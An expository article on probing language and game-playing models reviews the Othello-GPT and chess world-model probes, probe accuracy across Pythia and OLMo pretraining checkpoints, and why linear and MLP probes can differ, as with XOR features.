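Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in a form that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This was a reasonable reading of the table, because a linear probe should have found the colours if they lay along fixed directions in the hidden state. The random-network results also seemed to rule out the MLP probe computing the board by itself. On the random network's hidden states, the MLP's error rate was at most 2.5 points lower than the linear probe's, so its extra capacity helped little on an untrained network.

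The comparison shows that training made the board much easier to decode with an MLP, but not that the network stores the board nonlinearly. An MLP can also combine two simpler properties, each stored along its own direction.

### Mine, theirs or empty

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same trained network with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether it was black or white. On 1,000 held-out games, their best linear probe scored 99.6%. With the original colour labels, linear probes scored 75.0% and MLP probes 98.7%.

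A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Let r be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc. Then

r = c × t and c = r × t.

Suppose the hidden state stores r for each square along one direction and t along another. A disc's colour depends on whether the two agree. A linear probe can read either one but, as in the earlier example of two yes-or-no facts, cannot determine whether they agree. The MLP probe therefore had to compute only one multiplication per square, since the network had already done the harder computation of applying the flips.

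Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a new copy of Othello-GPT on five million games and found that a linear probe could identify the side to move with over 99% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention. This supports the idea that the original linear probe could identify empty squares but was mostly at chance on the colours.

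Relative labels suit the task because the rules are the same for both players, so a network that stores "mine" and "theirs" can use one procedure to find legal moves for either side. Some of Othello-GPT's attention heads also attend only to every other move, which separates the current player's moves from the opponent's.

A linear probe that scores close to its floor can therefore mean that the network learned little about a property, or that the labels combine several things it stores separately. Comparing the trained network with a random copy can't distinguish the two. In Othello-GPT, the MLP probe's much larger gain suggested that the labels might be the problem. Researchers can also check this by fitting separate linear probes to positions with black to move and positions with white to move. Within each group the player to move is always the same, so labelling discs by colour or as the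 current player's and the opponent's differs only in name, and a linear probe should work with either. Researchers who try many sets of labels should also try them all on the random copy.

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the choice of labels with a hypothetical network that stores the squared distance between two objects. Its representation is linear in the squared distance but nonlinear in the distance itself, so whether a researcher calls it linear depends on which quantity they consider natural.

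Something probably went wrong with their own random-initialisation baseline. They report accuracies between 33.9% and 37% for linear probes on a random network, about what guessing among three labels would give. Naming each square's most common state at each point in the game scored 61.8%, and a properly fitted probe should not do much worse than that. Li and colleagues' linear probes reached 71% to 73% on random hidden states, but with the original labels, so the relative labels still lack a reliable random-initialisation baseline.

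### A predictor that never flips a disc

Garg's re-scoring supplies an input floor for both sets of labels. The predictor uses whether each square has been played, by which player and how many moves ago, but it never applies a flip. It classified 64% of the occupied squares correctly, and its overall accuracy was 0.80. The table compares this predictor with new probes that Garg trained on the hidden states of Li and colleagues' network, and gives the share of the headroom that each probe recovers.

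| Labels | Floor without flips | Linear probe | Share | MLP probe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

With the original labels, the linear probe is less accurate than a predictor that ignores flips, the main rule of the game. Its score is therefore not evidence that the network computes flips, even though Li and colleagues' linear probe was more accurate on the trained network than on a randomly initialised one. With the relative labels, the linear probe recovers nearly everything that the flips add.

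Garg reaches the same conclusion with conditional probing. Adding the hidden states to a linear probe on the placement information lowered accuracy by 0.001 for the original labels and raised it by 0.180 for the relative ones.

The conclusion about the original labels depends on how much information the predictor has. When Garg gave it only the move number and the square's position, the floor was 0.62 and the linear probe recovered 33% of the remaining distance. Adding information about the last four moves raised the floor to 0.66, and adding the full record of who placed each disc raised it to 0.80. A predictor that also estimated flips with a rule of thumb would score even higher.

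The MLP's share of 0.45 is probably too low. Garg had only about 4,700 training positions per square and reached 89% accuracy, well below the 98.3% that Li and colleagues obtained. With their score, the share would be about 0.9, although the two studies tested on different games. Li and colleagues also split their data by position instead of by game, so their probes may have trained on other positions from the test games. That cannot explain the contrast with the random copy, because the probes on that copy used the same split and still got a quarter of the labels wrong.

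### Editing the board

A probe can read the board accurately from Othello-GPT's hidden state even if the network doesn't use that information to predict moves. To test whether the network uses it, Li and colleagues changed the hidden state while keeping the input moves the same. They used gradient descent to adjust the hidden state until the MLP probe's output for a chosen square changed to a different colour. They repeated the adjustment at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore information from the unedited state. If the network uses the board information, its predictions should now be legal moves on the edited board.

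For each edit, they took the network's top N predictions, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have memorised moves for them. The average there fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

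Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition at each layer,

x′ = x + α p,

where x is the hidden state, p is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the size of the change. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the earlier method. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 2.73 without an edit. These results show that the later layers use the information, and that the relative labels match the form in which they use it.

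The board doesn't explain everything the network does. From around the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. Edits still worked late in the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

In Baldwin's experiments, board probes were most accurate at layer 6, but replacing the whole board worked most cleanly at layers 4 and 5. To replace the board, Baldwin ran the linear probe in reverse, generating a complete hidden state from a desired board. Edits to single squares sometimes changed other squares too. In one case, changing the disc on A1 also changed B2 in the internal board, and the predicted moves matched the unintended change. When Baldwin edited the side to move in an early layer, the later layers built a board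 with the colours roughly exchanged, which fits the relative encoding.

In another experiment, a high probe score did not lead to a successful edit. Baldwin generated games in which each player favoured one corner of the board and trained a network on them. A linear probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. For comparison, Baldwin used a network trained on ordinary random games, a stricter baseline than an untrained network because it also tracks the board. The probe reached 93% there, since discs piled up in one corner indicate the preference. The 6-point gain suggests that the new network had learned something about the players' preferences, but adding the probe's direction never fully reversed a preference. It also disturbed the network's internal board, so the direction probably mixed the preference with the positions of the discs.

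### From Othello to chess

The Othello result extends to other architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including T5 and Llama 2, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision and find that the models learned similar board features.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million chess games played by people, written as text and read one character at a time. Linear probes assigned each square one of 13 labels: empty, or one of six piece types for either player. Other linear probes predicted from the middle of a game whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1,550 or above 2,050. Karvonen also ran both kinds of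 probe on randomly initialised networks. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Network | Squares: random | Squares: trained | Normalised gain | Rating: random | Rating: trained | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 75.0 | 99.1 | 0.96 | 70.2 | 88.6 | 0.62 |
| 16 layers | 74.7 | 99.6 | 0.98 | 69.3 | 90.5 | 0.69 |

The normalised gains assume a maximum accuracy of 100%. This is exact for the board but too high for the rating, because a strong player can have a bad game. The normalised gains for the rating are therefore too low.

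Karvonen fitted separate square probes for white's moves and black's moves, which avoids the labelling problem in Othello. The random networks' 75% accuracy probably reflects how predictable chess positions are, since at least half the squares are always empty and many pieces stay on or near their starting squares for much of the game. The F1 scores support this, because the random networks scored about 0.82 for empty squares but only between 0.47 and 0.68 for the pieces. The trained networks scored at least 0.97 for every label.

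The rating probes on random networks became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen calls peculiar and does not explain. Random attention averages over the text, so the hidden state may contain rough counts of characters such as the symbols for captures and checks. These counts might help a probe predict rating if strong and weak players capture and give check at different rates.

Karvonen also edited the network's internal board by removing a piece it was about to move. Without the edit, about 41% of its moves were legal on the board with that piece missing. With the edit, 90% were legal for the smaller network and 92% for the larger. To test whether the networks use their estimate of skill, he took the average difference between hidden states from strong and weak players' games and added it to their hidden states. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's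 win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a different question. Their network, the move-choosing part of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, receives the current board as input, with one token per square. It doesn't have to reconstruct the position, so they probed for a future move instead: the one Leela would play after the opponent's reply. Given the square t₁ where the first move lands, the probe estimates where this later move will land:

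Pr(y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c).

Here h_y and h_t₁ are the hidden states of square y and of the first move's square, and the probe learns the matrices U and V and the offset c. The probe is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each hidden state separately but multiplies the two, so it can detect a relation between squares that a linear probe on their average would miss.

The probe found the right square 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialised copy. Both networks receive the whole board, so the random copy's low accuracy shows that a bilinear probe can't calculate the move from the positions of the pieces alone. Jenner and colleagues measured the 92% only on 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a smaller version of it did not. Probing the smaller network as well would have shown whether the future move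 is readable only in a network that solves the puzzle.

They also tested whether Leela uses this information. At layer 10, they replaced the hidden state of the later move's square with one from a slightly altered board on which a different first move was best. On average, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's own square, replacing the hidden state of the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

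## Probe accuracy from step 0 through pretraining

Comparing a trained network with a randomly initialised copy shows how much training changed a probe's score, but not when the change happened. Some developers publish checkpoints from throughout pretraining, so researchers can repeat a probe at each one and follow its score from the first step onwards. Four studies from 2026 did this with open language models. Several of their probes came close to their final score within the first ten billion tokens, and in two cases the model's own answers were still at chance at that point. All four used linear probes, and an MLP probe could give quite different curves on the same checkpoints.

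### Building a checkpoint series

Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints: step 0, steps that double from 1 to 512, and then every thousandth step up to 143,000. At each checkpoint, the researcher runs the same inputs through the model, fits a new probe to the hidden states, and scores it on held-out data. A new probe is needed each time because training keeps changing the directions that encode a property in the hidden states. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured this effect while a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model was trained further on code. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 when the probe was fitted at the start and then frozen. It fell only to 0.792 when a new probe was fitted at each checkpoint, so refitting removed about half of the drop.

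The researcher also has to choose a layer. A single layer used throughout may not be the one where the property is easiest to read at every checkpoint. The researcher can avoid this problem by using validation data to choose the best layer for each checkpoint. Choosing the layer with the highest test accuracy makes the scores too high, which is why Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their own earlier plots.

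Probe accuracy at step 0 is the baseline for later checkpoints. The step-0 checkpoint has the exact weights from which the trained model developed, unlike a new random initialisation. But each training run has only one such checkpoint, so it can't show how much accuracy varies across initialisations or provide a p-value. Steps 1, 2 and 4 don't count as additional random draws because the learning rate starts near zero, so their weights are almost the same as those at step 0.

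### High scores before training

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) probed Pythia models on tasks with two possible answers, such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84? Answer:". The probe used a single direction in the final hidden state at the end of the prompt. The model was counted as correct if it gave the right word or number a higher score than the wrong one, so chance is 0.50 for both the probe and the model. The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B.

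| Task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, end of training | Model's answers, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Whether "x is greater than y" is true | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Which of two people receives an object | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Is" or "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

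Probes already reach 86% to 89% accuracy at step 0, before the network has learned anything. The last two columns therefore don't show that Pythia computes which number is greater but fails to output the answer.

The probe itself can learn to compare the numbers. The data contain 1,000 pairs of numbers from 2 to 99, each in both orders. He and colleagues used cross-validation and kept the two orders of a pair in the same fold, so for Pythia-6.9B a probe tested on 64 and 84 had not trained on 84 and 64. (For Pythia-1B they did not group the number pairs at all.) But each number belongs to about 20 pairs, most of which are in the training data. From these the probe can learn a score s for every number, high for 97 and low for 5, just by recognising its token. The first number is then greater if

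s(first) − s(second) > 0.

This is a linear calculation, but the hidden state has to show which number came first. Suppose that attention in a random transformer simply averages all the tokens so far. After one layer, the last token's average is the same for both orders. After a second layer, which averages these averages, the token at position j of m has the weight

(1/m) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/m).

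Earlier tokens get more weight. In a ten-token prompt with the numbers in fifth and seventh place, their weights are 0.085 and 0.048. This difference lets a linear probe distinguish the two orders, even though no layer has compared the numbers.

He and colleagues therefore say that their number tasks don't show that Pythia encodes the comparison. A stricter test would keep all pairs containing certain numbers, such as 64, for the test data. A random vector for 64 contains no information about its size, so the step-0 score should drop to about chance. The "is" or "are" task already keeps its test nouns out of the probe's training data. Its step-0 score was 0.60 in Pythia-6.9B and 0.45 in Pythia-1B. With only 320 sentences and one set of initial weights per model, these departures from chance mean little, but a rise to 1.00 is clear evidence of learning.

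### When accuracy stops changing

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B at 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). The standard test had 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". At each layer, a linear probe classified sentences as morally loaded or neutral from their average hidden states. Averaged over all 16 layers, accuracy rose from 0.586 at step 0 to 0.942 at step 4,000, then stayed almost flat, reaching 0.953 at step 36,000.

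Much of the early rise may come from individual words becoming easier for the probe to read. A classifier given only which words a sentence contained scored 0.86, far above the step-0 probe. At step 1,000, the probe scored 0.731, still below the word classifier. The final probe scored 0.37 higher than the step-0 probe but only 0.09 higher than the word classifier.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs, in which the action stays the same and its moral status depends on a milder word. One pair contrasts "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" with the same sentence using "humiliate" instead of "protect". The pairs followed four constructions, which varied the motive, the target, the consequence or a person's role. The probe was trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth, which shared almost none of the changed words. A bag-of-words classifier,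 which ignores word order, scored 0.598 on this test. The probe scored 0.55 at step 0, which is close to chance. It had passed the bag-of-words score by step 2,000, when it scored 0.667, and it reached 0.78 at step 5,000 before levelling off at about 0.82 from step 9,000. The harder test thus detected learning that continued after the standard probe had saturated.

The bag-of-words floor is too weak to establish Reblitz-Richardson's conclusion that the model combines the words to judge the action. It treats "protect" and "innocent" as unrelated, whereas pretraining gives words with similar connotations similar vectors. In Leung's experiment with Gemma, this similarity was enough for a probe at the embedding layer to classify adjectives outside its training set perfectly. A probe could therefore do well on many of the moral sentences by detecting the kinder word, without relating it to the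 action. This shortcut doesn't work for some pairs, such as giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. An average of OLMo's trained word embeddings would be a better floor.

The dates at which probes first reach a given accuracy also depend on the input floor. Reblitz-Richardson recorded when each probe's average over the layers first reached 0.70, testing this time on sentences of the same kinds as in training:

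| Property | First checkpoint at 0.70 | Score from words alone |
|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 1,000 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.80 |
| Moral status in context | 5,000 | 0.63 |
| Correct syntax | 6,000 | 0.59 |

The properties appear in the same order as their word scores. When they appear may therefore reflect how accurate a probe can be on each dataset using only individual words, rather than the order in which the model learned the properties.

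To find out what happens after accuracy levels off, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the hidden states and measured the critical noise, the smallest amount that brings a probe's accuracy below 0.6. If two probes are both 95% accurate, the one whose examples lie farther from its boundary tolerates more noise. Mean critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which suggests a long period of change that did not show up in accuracy.

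But critical noise also depends on the scale of the hidden states, because doubling all activations doubles the noise that a probe can tolerate. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same average size, critical noise rose only from 13.8 to 15.0. Most of the change that accuracy didn't show was therefore a change in the size of the activations.

A smaller difference remained after rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and folk tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probe accuracy ended at 0.74 or 0.75 each time. After correction for scale, critical noise was 1.37 for the repeated statements and 1.75 and 1.87 for the two natural texts. The 95% interval for the difference in critical noise between the statements and the tales runs from 0.01 to 0.91, so this is weak evidence of a real difference that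 probe accuracy did not show.

### Locating an altered sentence

Probe accuracy can also saturate long before the model's behaviour does. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B a list of nine short, numbered sentences and altered its hidden states while it processed one of them. At every word of that sentence, they changed the hidden state h to

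h + α r v,

where v is a direction of length 1, r is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer, and α is the strength. Half the passages used random directions and half used directions associated with a concept, such as volcanoes. The prompt then asked which sentence had been altered. A linear probe had to find the sentence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the model's answer was whichever digit from 1 to 9 it scored highest. Guessing is right 11.1% of the time.

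With an alteration of strength 4 at the first layer and a probe at layer 24, probe accuracy was 37.2% at step 0, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels. At the next checkpoint, after 8.4 billion tokens, probe accuracy was 98.3%, while the accuracy of the model's answers was still 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the answers 89.6%. Nearly all of the improvement in the answers came after probe accuracy had almost reached its maximum.

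This comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled examples, while the model had to understand the question without any. A model trained on 8.4 billion tokens may not connect "altered" with anything in its hidden states, or may not yet follow questions of this kind. The probe result shows that the location can be decoded from the hidden states, but it doesn't show that the model has an answer it cannot express.

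The scores also depend heavily on the settings. With a strength of 1, the probe scored 18.3% at step 0 and 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. In the released model, moving the alteration from the first layer to layer 6 lowered the answer score from 89.6% to 37.7% and the probe score from 99.1% to 83.1%. Rubin and colleagues chose their main settings after seeing results for many combinations, and these settings gave the released model its highest answer score. Fixing the probe at layer 24 may also understate the step-0 baseline, since layer 60 was the best layer at step 0 when they selected the layer separately, at a strength of 2.

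Rubin and colleagues ran a separate test of whether the signal depends on the question, using three new random networks. These had the OLMo architecture and normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, so they were not copies of the step-0 checkpoint. The input was only the list of sentences followed by neutral text. They made the alteration at layer 6, always in a random direction, and the probe read layer 24 either just after the list or 256 tokens later. The table gives accuracy in per cent for these networks and for the pretrained model. At strength 0 nothing is altered, so the "correct" sentence is an arbitrary label.

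| Strength | Random: after the list | Random: 256 tokens later | Pretrained: after the list | Pretrained: 256 tokens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 50.7 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 19.1 | 53.0 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 21.5 | 48.1 | 14.3 |

In the random networks, altering a sentence leaves a trace in later tokens, and a stronger alteration leaves a clearer trace. Each test used new directions, so the probe couldn't rely on matching a familiar vector. In a purely linear network, opposite directions would leave opposite traces that cancel out on average, so the probe would have no consistent difference between positions to learn. The network's nonlinear parts must therefore help turn the alteration into a signal about its location. This signal depends on the format, since probes that scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered sentences scored 11.1% to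 12.2% without the numbering, although removing it also shortened the text.

The probes scored 14.3% and 14.1% on the pretrained model's controls, which have no alteration to find. Rubin and colleagues estimate that chance would produce scores this high less than 2% of the time, and they could not find the cause. At the more distant position, the pretrained model's scores with an alteration are no better than these controls. Taken literally, the table would mean that training improved the signal near the list and destroyed it further away. Rubin and colleagues draw no conclusion about how training affected the signal's spread, which is sensible while the controls remain unexplained. The random networks' controls are close to chance, so this problem does not undermine the finding that untrained weights can carry the signal.

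### Why correct answers can come later

The Pythia series provides a clearer example of information becoming decodable before the model answers correctly, because the probes started near chance. The table shows two models choosing between singular and plural verbs. In the harder sentences, another noun stands between the subject and the verb, and its number often differs from the subject's. The last row shows a choice between "herself" and "himself" instead.

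| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Answers, step 512 | Answers, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, simple agreement | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1B, harder agreement | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, harder agreement | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

At step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, the probes almost always correctly classified the subject as singular or plural, but the models chose verbs at random. In Pythia-6.9B the answers had improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so the probe was ahead only briefly, and the checkpoints are too far apart to time the gap precisely. On the last task, the probe and the answers improved together.

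He and colleagues trace the delay to the model's readout, the matrix that turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token has a row of weights w, and its score is h·w. The model prefers "are" to "is" when

h·(w_are − w_is) > 0.

A probe can learn whatever direction best separates singular from plural subjects, but the model's choice between "are" and "is" depends on the difference between their two unembedding rows, which training is still adjusting. In an invented example with two dimensions, the hidden state is h = (1, 0.5) for plural subjects and h = (−1, 0.5) for singular ones. A probe that uses the first number is always right. If the difference between the rows ("are" minus "is") is (0, 0.2), its dot product with h is 0.1 for both kinds of subject, so the model always scores "are" higher and is right half the time. If training then moves the difference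 to (0.3, 0.1) while the hidden states stay the same, the results are 0.35 for plural subjects and −0.25 for singular ones, and the model is right on both.

To test whether the readout lags behind, He and colleagues combined hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout of another. On text in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's step-256 readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the next-token loss on step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats. But English made up only 2.3% of this text, and for English the same swap raised the loss by 0.73 nats. The best available readout for English, from step 512, lowered it by just 0.05 nats. The large average improvement is therefore weak evidence of a lag in English, which made up most of Pythia's training data.

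A late readout also doesn't fully explain the agreement results. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, no readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better than chance on the simple sentences. The hidden states must also have changed for the answers to become correct, with information about number moving into directions the readout could use.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the readout affects the timing. He and colleagues trained three models of 31 million parameters from the same initial weights, changing only the readout's learning rate. They probed for which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, and compared the result with the class of the token the model predicted. The slower the readout learned, the further the model's predictions trailed the probe early in training. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, but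 only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting was run only once. The experiment also doesn't completely isolate the readout, because changing the readout changes how the rest of the network learns.

The scoring method also affects the size of the gap. He and colleagues compared only two tokens, which is a lenient test. On sentences such as "The author that admires the senators", the fully trained Pythia-6.9B ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one ("likes" above "like", for example) 75% of the time, but never ranked it first among all tokens.

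### Tracking what the prompt says

The gap between probe accuracy and output accuracy can also grow during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia models prompts that assign a task word to each of six names, followed by distracting text and a question about one name. They drew new names and words for each prompt, so a probe can't succeed by memorising which word goes with which name. A probe that detected only which six words were present would have an accuracy of one in six, or 0.167.

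In Pythia-1.4B, with the layer chosen once and then fixed, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 at the first checkpoint to 0.972 at the last, while the model's own accuracy reached 0.610. The gap between the two widened by about 0.18 with every tenfold increase in training steps. On the questions the final model got wrong, the probe was right 95.3% of the time. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no evidence that the probe started to improve earlier than the output, but they couldn't date the probe's rise properly because its accuracy was already above 0.167 at the first checkpoint. In a separate set of runs with probes at a middle layer, probe accuracy rose clearly in the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters but stayed near or below 0.167 in the two smallest.

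When a probe on the hidden state is right and the model's answer is wrong, the information may still have reached the model's output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, let the hidden state equal Z, and let the model's scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0, which is wrong when Z = 1. A probe on the hidden state is right in both cases. But the second score is −2 when Z = 0 and −1 when Z = 1, so the correct answer can be recovered from the scores too.

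To look for such a loss, they trained one classifier on Pythia-1.4B's final hidden states and another on its scores for the 25 possible task words. On 193 errors from the last checkpoint, the classifiers had accuracies of 14.0% and 18.1%, with no detectable difference between them. Both accuracies were low, probably because the classifiers had only 20 training examples per word and the test prompts were worded differently, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

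Ravulapalli and Chadha also edited the hidden state to push the model from its wrong answer towards another word. When they supplied the correct word, the edit repaired 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000, 239 of 298 at step 8,000 and 241 of 271 at step 143,000. When they used the word the probe predicted, it repaired 3, 56 and 174 at the same checkpoints. The two edits are identical when the probe predicts the correct word, so the whole difference comes from errors where its prediction was wrong. By step 8,000, the model's later layers could already use the correct word when the edit supplied it, but the probe seldom predicted that word. The researchers edited different layers at different checkpoints, and the repairs don't show that the unedited model relies on the same direction.

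## Why an MLP probe can sit at the floor early in training

If a researcher fits linear and MLP probes at every checkpoint of a pretraining run, the linear probe's score can climb over the first few thousand steps while the MLP probe's score stays where it was at step 0. The usual explanation is that the MLP probe, which can compute everything a linear probe can, could already predict the property from the untrained network. In other cases, both probes stay near chance because the property takes more computation than the network or the probe has learned to do, or because the probe itself failed.

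The checkpoint studies of OLMo and Pythia used only linear probes, so they can't show how often each of these happens. This account is an inference from a worked example and from experiments that each test one part of it.

### Updates to the network and updates to the probe

"Early in training" can refer to the network or to the probe. A Pythia network at step 512 has had few updates, but a researcher can train a probe on its hidden states for as long as they like. They can also train a probe on a fully trained network and stop after very few updates.

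Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained MLP probes on six fully trained language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each probe trained for 30 epochs with all its data in a single batch, so it had only 30 updates. Many of the probes on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had not fitted their training data by then. Their median training loss was 2.40, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 9%. A low held-out score from such a probe is weak evidence about the hidden states.

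### A floor that is already high

The clearest case is an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two facts is true. Let a and b be the two facts, each coded +1 if true and −1 if false, and suppose their four combinations are equally common. Suppose also that the step-0 hidden state carries a and b along separate directions. This is realistic for facts about which words a sentence contains, because even a random network gives each word its own vector.

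A logistic probe estimates the probability that a XOR b is true as

p = σ(w₁a + w₂b + c),

where σ is the logistic function. Starting from zero, a small increase in w₁ improves the prediction in two of the four cases and worsens it by the same amount in the other two. The same goes for w₂ and c. The loss is therefore lowest when all three are zero, and the probe gives every input a probability of 0.5.

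A flat boundary can do better than this, because the rule "true unless both a and b are −1" is right in three of the four cases, or 75%. Logistic regression doesn't learn that rule when the data are balanced, because it minimises log loss rather than the number of errors. But if the training data are slightly unbalanced, the weights move slightly away from zero, and the probe correctly classifies whichever cases make up more than a quarter of the data. Its accuracy on balanced test data can then be 25%, 50% or 75%. A linear probe for an XOR therefore has to beat 75%, not just 50%, to show that the XOR has its own direction.

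An MLP probe needs only two ReLU units:

m = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a).

The sum m is 2 when a and b differ and 0 when they agree, so a threshold of 1 gives the right answer every time.

Suppose the network learns during training to compute the XOR and write it along a third direction. In this invented example, the value along that direction is correct for 80% of inputs at step 1,000 and for all inputs at step 10,000.

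| Checkpoint | What the hidden state carries | Logistic probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | a and b | 50% | 100% |
| Step 1,000 | a, b and an XOR direction that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 100% |
| Step 10,000 | a, b and an exact XOR direction | 100% | 100% |

By step 10,000 the linear probe has gained 50 points over its floor and the MLP probe has gained nothing. Both results are correct, because training changed the form of the information about the XOR but not the amount, and only the linear probe is sensitive to its form. If the network had discarded a and b by step 1,000, the MLP probe would have dropped to 80%, below its floor, even though the network was learning the XOR.

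The floor for an MLP probe can also be high because the probe memorises labels. In Ray Choudhury and Kalra's part-of-speech experiment, this memorisation narrowed trained BERT's lead over its randomly initialised copy.

### Exclusive-ors in real language models

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, tested whether trained models make XORs linearly readable. Marks took 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated with "not", put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each, and ran them through Llama-2-13B. At layer 14, a linear probe could tell with near-perfect accuracy whether a new statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", a combination the model has no obvious use for.

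As a baseline, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices. Like the re-randomising in Heap and colleagues' work, this keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys the arrangement training produced. Linear probes on the shuffled model could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but they did not beat 75% on the XOR. Training had therefore made the XOR easier for a linear probe to read, as in the worked example. An MLP probe on the shuffled model would test the other half of the example, but Marks reports only linear probes.

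In the comments on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one reader informally reported that, across Pythia-70m checkpoints, probe accuracy on an XOR exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at step 16,000, about a ninth of the way through training. Another reader, using a different model and film-style sentiment labels from product reviews, got over 90% on the separate features but no more than 75% on their XOR, in what they called a preliminary result. Whether a model represents XORs linearly may therefore depend on the model and the features.

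Even when a linear XOR appears, it may be a side effect of other things the model learned. Marks's preferred guess is that the probe adds up many learned features that each correlate slightly with some combination of a and b. Another suggestion in the comments is interference. If the same attention heads help compute both features, the representation of a will differ slightly depending on b, and a probe can detect that difference.

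The result on the shuffled model may seem to conflict with the earlier example in which a single random ReLU unit let a linear probe decide whether two facts agree. That unit had only a and b as inputs. In a real hidden state, thousands of other things vary too. Write a unit's input as w₁a + w₂b + n, where n is the contribution of everything else, roughly normal with standard deviation σₙ. For small weights, averaging over inputs gives

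average of (output × a) ≈ 0.5 w₁

average of (output × ab) ≈ 0.4 w₁w₂ / σₙ.

The product ab is the XOR with its sign reversed. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions that vary about equally, a typical random weight is σₙ/64, and the unit correlates about one-eightieth as strongly with the XOR as with a. A linear probe would need many such units and many labelled examples to combine signals this weak.

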